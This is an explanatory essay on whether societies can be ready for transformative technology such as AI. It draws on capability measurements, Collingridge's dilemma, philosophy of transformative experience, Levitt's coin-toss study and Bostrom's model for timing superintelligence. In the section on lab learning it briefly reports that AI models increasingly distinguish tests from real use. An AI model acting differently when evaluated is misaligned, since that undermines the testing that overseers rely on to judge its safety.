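# How prepared a society can be for transformative technology, and whether readiness can be tested in advance

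## What does it mean for a society to be ready for a transformative technology?

A transformative technology is one that changes most of a society's economy and institutions, on the scale of the industrial revolution. A society's readiness is how well it could use such a technology, and limit the harm, if it arrived now. The main current case is artificial intelligence, but people earlier argued about readiness for nuclear power and genetic engineering too.

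People use "transformative" loosely, and consultancies apply it to new software for banks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the uses into levels. Nuclear weapons changed a single domain, warfare, while electricity changed nearly every part of life. The industrial revolution went further and changed the long-run trends in income, health and energy use. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well equipped. Of these examples, only the industrial revolution meets the definition above. But much of the evidence on readiness has to come from smaller cases, because the industrial revolution and the move from hunting and gathering to farming are the only two changes of the largest size so far.

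Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which requires a system to match or beat humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People disagree about whether AGI would transform society at all. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide them into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that the two camps differ less over technical facts than over how technological change has worked in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI could change a whole society while still falling well short of human ability, so doubts about AGI do not by themselves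 settle whether a society needs to be ready.

The speed of recent progress makes that question pressing in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task leading models can complete, based on the time it takes a person. In its original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially, but warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says AI may be about doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, although Anthropic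 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Those figures are weighted towards work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. People therefore disagree about how soon the largest changes will come, but much less about the direction of change. A judgment of readiness may be out of date within a year because the technology has changed.

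### Safe, governable, adaptable to

People who call a society ready may mean that the technology is safe enough. They may also mean that institutions can govern it, with regulators who understand it, courts that can assign blame, and somebody with the authority to stop a bad use. Or they may mean that people can adapt to it in their work, schooling and habits. Bengio and colleagues include institutional capacity, technological literacy, digital infrastructure and cultural norms among the characteristics that shape how a community should prepare for AI risks. A developer could not improve these much by improving its product, because they are not properties of the AI system.

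A society can meet some of these conditions without meeting others, as genetically modified foods show. Companies began selling the foods in the 1990s with permission from regulators, who judged them safe enough. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes how public opposition then caught both the industry and policymakers off guard. The mistrust has lasted some thirty years, and many people still object on absolute moral grounds while understanding very little about how the foods are made.

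The institutions bear some responsibility for the outcome, even if the product was ready and the public was not. A regulator that examines a food's toxicity but never asks whether people want to eat it has examined only part of its problem. Refusal is also not always a failure to adapt, since a society may understand a technology well enough and still not want it. In either case, another laboratory test of the food would have settled very little.

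### How fast, and how much harm

Readiness also depends on how fast the technology arrives. A country that could retrain its clerks over thirty years might fail badly if it had only three. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that when earlier general-purpose technologies automated work, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour, but a rapid rise of AI could leave them too little time to do so again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, "a century in a decade", in which institutions would face a hundred years' worth of new technology in ten. Institutions as capable as today's could fail under those conditions.

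Adoption also happens faster in some places than others. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. They also report that over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Talking about "society" as a whole hides these differences. One country may be adapting to a technology that has barely reached its neighbour, whose lawmakers and teachers will have had no practice with it.

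Readiness also depends on the standard of acceptable harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares deaths from nuclear power and coal. The 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later deaths from radiation-induced cancer at about 4,000. In the United States, respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. By these figures, the worst civilian nuclear accident caused less than a third as many deaths as American coal plants did in one year. Judged by deaths alone, any society ready for coal was more than ready for nuclear power, yet people feared nuclear power far more.

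Standards other than the count are also reasonable. According to the same article, a few decades of operation may be too short to reveal the worst harm a reactor can cause. Long-lived waste and the possible diversion of material to weapons also remain open problems. People may also care whether harm comes gradually or all at once, and whether the victims had any say. But "ready" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a standard, and disputes about readiness are often disputes about that choice.

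"Not ready" can therefore be several different complaints. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, makes a complaint about governance. It cites reports that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, just after the company announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. An economist might instead be worried about unemployment, and might be content if the technology came more slowly. Someone else might accept the speed and the institutions but tolerate less risk. Better tests would address only some of these complaints.

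### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if everyone agreed on a speed and a standard, a society would still have trouble preparing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say where it should go. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

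A new technology's effects are hard to see at first because they depend on what companies build with it and how people rearrange their lives around it, and neither has happened yet. Once those things have happened, the technology is harder to control because many people have money or habits at stake. For example, governments began to clean up cars only after manufacturers had put millions of polluting ones on the road.

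Societies have controlled some technologies over the last half-century, so the dilemma cannot be absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies conditions that make it less severe. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to limit. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the possible paths to disaster are hard to calculate, but competent organisations run standardised equipment at few enough sites for regulators to build in many layers of precaution. The dilemma is most severe when the harm depends on how people choose to behave, or when one name covers many loosely related techniques, as the article says of artificial intelligence. A rule aimed at "AI" may cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones, and a claim that society is ready for "AI" is imprecise for the same reason.

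Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer systems that tolerate error, and to favour many small units over a few enormous ones, so that a wrong decision would be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma constantly but engage far less with the rest of his argument. Rahwan and colleagues propose to address the lack of early knowledge by running experiments in which volunteers use a simulated version of a technology that does not yet exist. The method could provide some of that knowledge earlier, but its weak point is that it depends on people in a simulation behaving as real users eventually will.

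Bengio and colleagues describe a problem for AI similar to Collingridge's, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse for some risks than others, because evidence of some harms appears much earlier.

### When a risk shows itself

A risk is testable in advance if a trial, experiment or inspection can reveal it before general release. For example, an engineer can run a new engine on a bench and measure its exhaust fumes, whose chemistry is already known even if the engine's design is new. Lab learning means discovering harm in this way, through time and research and without general use. It is not always conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released AI models with extra safeguards because their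 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Other risks appear only when a technology is in wide use, because the harm is rare, builds up slowly, or comes from many users affecting one another. A smartphone trial with two hundred teenagers, for example, could not have shown what happens to friendship once every classmate has one. For these risks, a society depends on learning by doing, which means finding out about harm only through real use. The boundary between these risks and those that can be caught in a lab can shift as knowledge grows. Refrigerants containing chlorine seemed benign for decades, and inspecting a single refrigerator would not have revealed the harm. Research by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland in the 1970s identified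 how the escaping gases destroy the ozone layer. If anyone had known to look for that mechanism earlier, lab learning might have caught it before the refrigerators were sold.

A common compromise is staged release, which expands use in steps, with a check before each one. This lets a society learn by doing while few people are exposed. It can still miss harms that arise only when more people use the technology than did in any early stage.

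An unrecoverable failure is one after which a society has no chance to correct the mistake. This is a stronger condition than practical irreversibility. Abolishing electricity now would be catastrophic, for example, but people can and do keep fixing its problems. Before new particle colliders opened at Brookhaven in the United States and at CERN near Geneva, some people feared that a collision might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Most physicists thought this remote or impossible, and it did not happen, but if it had, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake. Some AI researchers think superintelligence could also cause an unrecoverable failure. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A test might in principle reveal an unrecoverable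 failure beforehand. If it does not, learning by doing is no help, because the society would discover the mistake only when it was too late to correct it.

Societies can prepare for danger in two broad ways, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave their usual names, anticipation and resilience, in 1988. Anticipation means preventing a danger identified beforehand. His example, quoted in the magazine article *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), is banning the sale of a particular drug. Resilience is the general ability to absorb and recover from dangers that nobody identified beforehand, or in his phrase, "learning to bounce back". In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Resilience can help with dangers that anticipation misses, but only if the society survives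 them.

A society that judges itself unready can also try to halt work on the technology, through either a pause or a moratorium. Work resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides to lift it. A moratorium therefore shifts the burden of making the case about readiness from those who want more time to those who want to proceed. Biologists placed a moratorium of this kind on some of the first DNA-splicing experiments in the early 1970s, and the work went ahead under tighter laboratory rules once the relevant experts had assessed the danger and were satisfied.

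## Is a society facing new technology like a person facing parenthood or adulthood?

Couples who hesitate to have a child are often told not to wait until they are ready, because nobody ever fully is. The same reasoning could apply to a society. If no society can be ready for a transformative technology before it arrives, being unready is no reason to delay. Comparing humanity to an adolescent whose power has outgrown its maturity supports caution instead, since parents make a twelve-year-old wait to drive even if nobody is ever fully ready to.

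*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies the adolescence comparison to AI. It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who has detected an alien signal hopes to represent humanity to the aliens, and a panel asks what single question she would put to them. She says she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

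Amodei thinks humanity is about to gain enormous power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems are mature enough to handle it. But he does not recommend waiting until they are. He calls the passage inevitable, thinks the odds of getting through it are good if people act carefully, and wants limited rules now, with stronger ones if evidence of danger accumulates. His position depends heavily on the passage being inevitable. But unlike growing up, building more powerful AI is a choice for companies such as his, and governments can restrict them.

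L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has connected parenthood with technology. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) uses having a first child as its main example. In *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, she discussed social media as something that changes what its users want, much as parenthood or fighting in a war does. Her concern was consent, rather than any case against waiting. If a technology changes people's preferences, they have little basis for deciding beforehand whether to use it. Paul's book gives the reasoning behind that worry and the best available explanation of why a person might never be fully ready for a child.

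### Paul's argument

Paul uses "transformative" to describe an experience's effect on a person rather than a technology's effect on an economy. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what having it is like, and she could not have learned this any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains the idea with a thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She may have studied the physics of colour and read many descriptions of red, but she does not know what seeing red is like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, goals or way of approaching life. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative. Paul thinks becoming a parent is usually transformative in both ways.

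This is a problem for the standard account of rational choice, which Villiger (2024) describes in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate. The chooser gives each possible outcome of an option a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. She does this for every option and picks the one with the highest total. For example, a $100 bet with an even chance of winning $105 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so by this rule she should take it.

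A prospective parent can estimate how likely many outcomes are, but Paul argues that she cannot work out how much she would value them. Much of the value of being a parent lies in what living that life would be like for her. She would normally judge this by imagining it, but she cannot imagine an experience of a kind she has never had. She also cannot rely only on what she does know, such as the cost of childcare, because the value she is missing might be good or bad enough to outweigh all of it.

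Parenthood would also change a prospective parent's priorities, so even if she somehow learned how much she would enjoy it, she would still have to decide whether her present or future priorities should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an extreme example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and it does not comfort him that he might be happy as a rich man.

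Paul's argument is less damaging under a different view of rationality. Economists often treat a choice as rational if the person's preferences are consistent, wherever those preferences came from. As Villiger points out, someone could then rationally choose to have a child without working out what parenthood would be like. Other critics say that such choices merely involve great uncertainty, which decision theory can already handle. These replies defend the theory, but they don't much help a couple deciding whether to have a child, who still need some basis for forming a preference.

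### What someone can know beforehand

Several philosophers reply that prospective parents know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points to people who helped to raise a much younger sibling, or who watched a close friend become a parent. Nat Sharadin notes that parenthood usually brings tiredness and a shortage of money, which a graduate student may already know well. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough of this experience has already been through the transformation, so parenthood is no longer transformative for them. This lets Paul keep her definition, but she also concedes that people can acquire some of the knowledge through smaller, safer experiences.

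Testimony may help even when nobody can describe the experience. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys it, though none of them can explain what it was like. It would be reasonable to look, because the decision depends on how good the experience was, and people who have looked can report that. Paul objects that a choice made on other people's valuations is not authentic, meaning it does not come from the chooser's own grasp of what she values. She makes an exception where science can predict very accurately how good or bad the outcome will be, as when someone refuses heroin without trying it first.

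Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens Paul's claim that novelty creates a special obstacle, though people might predict both badly.

Sarah Moss identified another weakness of testimony. In her example, half of people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will be in the second group cannot take 50% as her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous. Parents' reports are useful to someone only if she resembles those parents in the ways that matter, and before becoming a parent she may not know what those ways are.

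Paul's own solution relies on a higher-order preference about whether to acquire new experiences and preferences at all. A person can ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. Few philosophers have accepted this. Villiger relays the complaint that if the value of discovery lies in the experience, it is as unknown beforehand as the rest of the experience. If it lies elsewhere, Paul has to explain why the unknown value of the experience could not outweigh it. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. And a couple who had a child mainly to discover who they would become would be giving too little thought to the child.

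Richard Pettigrew tries to repair the calculation instead. He would use data on how other people's preferences changed to estimate how this person's might, then take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose she currently values parenthood at −2 and her likely later self would value it at +6. With equal weights the average is +2 and she should become a parent, but if her present self gets 80% of the weight, the average falls to −0.4 and she should not. The method makes the problem tractable, but the answer can depend entirely on weights that can't be derived from data. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that there is no reliable way to compare the satisfactions of such different selves on one scale.

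Some philosophers offer advice that doesn't require estimating the unknown value. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study "awareness growth", in which someone's list of possible outcomes gets longer as she learns. A person who expects her list to grow can plan for that, for example by keeping some savings for a problem she cannot yet name. Marcus Arvan advises people to cultivate resilience and accept that they can plan only so much of life, which is close to Wildavsky's advice to whole societies. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul, suggested making them less abrupt and easier to reverse. For example, two people thinking about marriage might live together first.

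### Do people wait too long?

The advice not to wait for readiness also includes a factual claim, that people put off major changes for longer than is good for them. The economist Steven Levitt tested something close to this in *Heads or Tails* (2020) by inviting undecided people to let a coin decide. His website opened in January 2013 and collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their current happiness, and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They then tossed a randomised virtual coin, which came up either for making the change or for leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom he could ask separately.

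The coin toss avoids a problem with ordinary comparisons. People who quit their jobs differ in many ways from people who stay, so if the quitters are happier, quitting may not be the reason. But people who get heads are, on average, just like people who get tails. Many of Levitt's volunteers followed the coin toss, even on questions that outside raters considered important, such as leaving a partner or going back to school. On those questions, getting heads raised the share of people who made a change by about 11 percentage points.

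To estimate how a change affected happiness, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share of each group that had changed. For important decisions, the estimated effect after six months was about 2.2 points on a scale that his 2016 working paper gives as running from 1 to 10. But the figures imply that the heads group as a whole was only about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group, a gap Levitt attributes entirely to the roughly one person in nine whose behaviour the coin altered. He found no clear effect on happiness after two months, and none in either survey for less important choices, such as dyeing one's hair.

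If people chose well, those who were truly undecided should have ended up about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. He also found that they made changes less often in the first two months than they had predicted but had caught up by six months, so they seem to have delayed changes rather than refused them. In a press release from Oxford University Press, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), his rule of thumb for people who cannot decide is to "choose the action that represents a change".

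Levitt acknowledges that the volunteers were unusual. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his economics franchise, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing at least to consider letting a coin settle a major decision. Only 8,159 people completed the six-month survey, partly because the study ended before some of them were due to receive it. The volunteers rated their own happiness, although their friends gave similar accounts. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is so large on a ten-point scale that it is hard to take literally.

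Levitt's coin-toss experiment included the question "Should I have a child?", but it provides almost no evidence about parenthood. People tossed a coin on that question 415 times, and the estimated effect of going ahead was negative in both surveys, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. A child conceived after the toss could not normally have been born before the six-month survey, so Levitt was measuring how people felt about trying for a baby or expecting one. His evidence for making changes sooner comes mostly from people who left jobs and partners.

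Applying Levitt's rule of thumb to a society would be a mistake. His result is an average over thousands of separate decisions, and some of the people who made a change presumably regretted it. A society introducing a transformative technology gets only one outcome. Most of his volunteers could also recover from a bad choice, for instance by finding another job. And the rule is for people who are evenly balanced between two options, while arguments about a technology are usually about whether a society is in that position.

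### Whom could a society ask?

Both of the difficulties Paul describes have counterparts in a society facing new technology. Nobody can say in advance how life with the technology will feel, and the people living with it may come to want different things than the people who made the decision did. Her argument does not apply literally, however, because a society has no single mind that could imagine what its future will feel like.

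The best replies to Paul depend on earlier cases, and a society has far fewer of these than a couple does. Prospective parents can consult millions of people who have already had children, and the mystery box is a reasonable gamble only because other people have looked inside. The only precedents for a change on the largest scale are farming and the industrial revolution, and neither involved machines that could do intellectual work. Moss's problem is also worse for a society. People who expect AI to resemble electricity will make different forecasts from people who expect it to resemble nuclear weapons, and there are too few past cases to show which comparison is better.

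The astronomer in *Contact* wants to ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence, and Amodei wishes he had their answer. But it would be less useful than a parent's advice, because only civilisations that survived could answer. They might credit their survival to wisdom when it was mostly luck, and nobody could interview the civilisations that did the same things and died.

When a technology spreads unevenly, a country that adopts it late can partly make up for its own lack of experience by looking at what happened to schools and employment in a country that adopted it early, much as a younger couple watches friends with a baby. This works best for harms that stay where the technology is used. It would not work for a danger that reached every country at once.

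The lack of elders also weakens the adolescence comparison. Teenagers grow up among adults who have been through the same stage and can set limits. Most teenagers also become more sensible with age, without a programme designed to make them so, but institutions don't reliably improve with time. After ten years, a legislature might understand a technology better, or it might have lost its best people and their knowledge. Amodei's comparison fairly describes power growing faster than judgment, but it gives no reason to expect judgment to catch up.

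### Who is choosing?

People often choose to become parents, but adolescence happens to them regardless. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, whose work Villiger summarises, distinguish transformative experiences that people choose from those that happen to them, such as the onset of a genetic disease. They add a third kind, in which someone chooses an action without considering that it might transform her, as when a rescuer pulls a child out of the path of a car and is disabled by the collision. They think most transformative experiences are of this third kind. A new technology can affect different people in all three ways at once. The engineers who build it have chosen it, a worker whose job disappears has not, and a person who signs up for a useful app may never have considered that it could change what she wants.

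*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from Ullmann-Margalit and extends it to groups. People "opt" when they face a momentous change and take it up as their own. They "convert" when somebody pushes them into a new outlook, and they "drift" when they enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that under AI's influence, people can still appear to opt when they are really converting or drifting. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to have made the degree valuable, but AI then automates much of the entry-level work the degree was supposed to lead to. Nobody deceived the student, but the decision depended on what the rest of society was doing with the same technology, which one applicant could not control. Ji adds that disadvantaged people are the least able to bear the consequences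 when such a choice goes wrong.

Parents, too, make transformative choices for children who cannot consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses deaf children who may receive cochlear implants, which work best if fitted before the age of about three. The parents must choose between two very different lives for the child, in a hearing or a deaf community, and their choice will shape who the child becomes. But they are choosing for somebody they know and usually love, and they will live with the result. A company or government that releases a transformative technology chooses for millions of strangers, many of whom live under other governments and have no vote on the matter.

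Pettigrew's method fits a society better than it fits a person. Paul objected that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. In a society, many of the future selves are other people, so averaging across them is an ordinary, if difficult, problem of collective choice. But the weights become politically contentious, because a young person and a worker close to retirement may want different weights on the future, and each has a reasonable case.

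If people are glad of a technology afterwards, that does not show that their society was ready for it or that the choice was fair. Their answers would still be informative. People with serious conditions, from paraplegia to kidney failure, consistently rate their own wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be in that state. By analogy, people who dread a technology may underestimate how well they would adapt. But as Ji notes, a life that someone drifted into may also turn out to be satisfying. Heavy users of social media may say that they would not give it up, but social media helped to form that preference.

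### What only the change can teach

Parents usually survive their mistakes, and they often do better with a second child. A society can also learn from many technological failures, but not from an unrecoverable one. The saying that nobody is ever fully ready for children has some force as advice to a society when early mistakes are recoverable, but when they may not be, the fact that nobody can be fully ready is a reason for more care. The saying also leaves out the danger of not changing, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

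The comparison with parenthood is still partly right, because some readiness comes only from going through the change. A parent can read about colic for months, but she learns to soothe her own baby by trying. Similarly, teachers cannot fully learn how pupils will use a tool before any pupil has used it, and judges cannot build up case law before there are any cases. A society that insisted on complete readiness would never adopt anything, so the demand is unreasonable even for a dangerous technology.

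That is a much weaker conclusion than "do not wait". It covers only knowledge that comes from use, and leaves open how much a society could learn or build first. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that having a child is less of a leap than Paul suggests, because the decision usually comes during a longer period of learning and thinking about parenthood. People can work towards something whose value they do not yet fully grasp, and understand it better as they go. On this view, there was no single moment when the couple had to be ready.

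The speed of the change matters too. Psychotherapy and psychedelic-assisted therapy can both alter a patient's personality, but Villiger reports more doubt about whether patients can give informed consent to the psychedelic kind. One possible reason is that psychedelic-assisted therapy can change them quickly, while psychotherapy tends to work slowly. A slower change gives patients more chances to notice what is happening and stop. Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion about living together before marriage has the same advantage, and so does releasing a technology in stages.

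Small steps can also hide a large change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses love as an example. Coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does the dinner that follows, but decades later both people may have lives and priorities they could not have imagined at the start. If a society adopts a technology this way, each step may look harmless because the earlier steps have already changed the people judging it. Going slowly therefore gives a society a chance to learn and turn back only if it compares its position with where it started, as well as with the previous step.

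## Does waiting leave a society better prepared?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. A delay does not by itself make a society readier, though the proposal assumes that readiness grows as the years pass. Whether waiting helps depends on what people do with the time and what they lose by delaying.

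### What a delay can buy

Researchers could use a delay to make the technology safer, and companies could use it to make the technology harder to steal. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, says he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A delay like this has a definite goal, so people could tell when it had been met.

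Governments also need to prepare. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND on what the United States should build, including technology for verifying international agreements, regulators with relevant expertise, emergency plans and wider public understanding of AI. More money could speed up some of this, but officials need time to gain experience.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an article for the Global Priorities Project, make a broader case for a slow "takeoff", the time between the first AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. Takeoff might last days, months or decades. They argue that safety research today is limited because nobody knows what form the dangerous systems will take. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several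 times more valuable. Concern would also have time to spread through society, perhaps as widely as concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times larger. Competitors could also catch up, so the world would depend less on one system behaving well, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether having many competitors is good overall.

Those multipliers are guesses, but the reasoning behind them matters for anyone planning a delay. Most of the benefits of a delay come from time after near-human AI exists, so a pause that came too early would give researchers more years of near-sighted work and the public little new reason for concern. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a discussion between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with a similar worry: "If we pause now, people still won't understand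 what's at stake."

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff where they can, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. In a slow takeoff, many other people would eventually work on safety too, so one researcher's early work matters more if the takeoff is fast.

### The surgery comparison

Delay also leads to more deaths if the technology would have saved lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh those lives against the benefits of more safety research. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent most of these deaths.

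Bostrom compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she might live for several months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk of killing her on the table, but could give her many healthy years. She might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but she could die while she waits. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it instead to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe.

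His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

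(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This figure is so high almost entirely because it assumes a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the result still depends on assuming an enormous medical benefit that would reach everyone.

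### How long to wait

A society can also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate k. If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁.

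The first term is the life she can expect before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by the long life that follows. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best moment to launch, which is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the risk is already below that level, the best choice is to launch at once. This is because people die during each year of waiting, while the delay reduces the risk by roughly k times whatever risk remains. As the risk shrinks, each extra year reduces it by less, until the deaths outweigh the gain in safety.

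Suppose that m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%, which matches Irving's estimate. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano also gives a 50% chance of disaster if development goes as fast as possible. The answer then depends on how fast safety research works.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch once risk is below | Best wait | Expected life-years |
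|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 700 |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years | About 900 |
| 1 | 2.4% | About 3 years | About 1,270 |

These results agree with the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which express progress as a yearly percentage fall in risk. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds it optimal to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year and to wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. A k of 1 corresponds to a yearly fall of 63%, which lies between his entries for 50% (a wait of 3.9 years) and 90% (1.7 years). A commenter noticed that one entry in the table is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

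The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is at most about 9.6 years for any value of k, so a delay from 2026 to 2040 would be too long in this model. A lower starting risk shortens the wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that surveys report median estimates of 5 to 10%. At those levels, with k at 0.1, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

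However, nobody has measured k. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* sets its rate of safety progress by assuming that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40%. Varying that assumption gives rates from 0.060 to 0.117 a month, nearly a twofold range, and the assumption is a judgment that isn't based on data.

The death rate is also questionable. An m₀ of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's figure gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are fairly young. Using 0.75% in the formula with k at 0.1 lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 20. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since today's population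 will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even so, this correction alone makes a delay until 2040 look reasonable on Bostrom's own terms.

Better medicine would further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a society that becomes confident it can cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence. It might then sensibly wait 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the end. A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though Bostrom admits it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far.

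### Impatience and caution

The simple model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now, and 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Many people would disagree with both assumptions, so Bostrom varies them.

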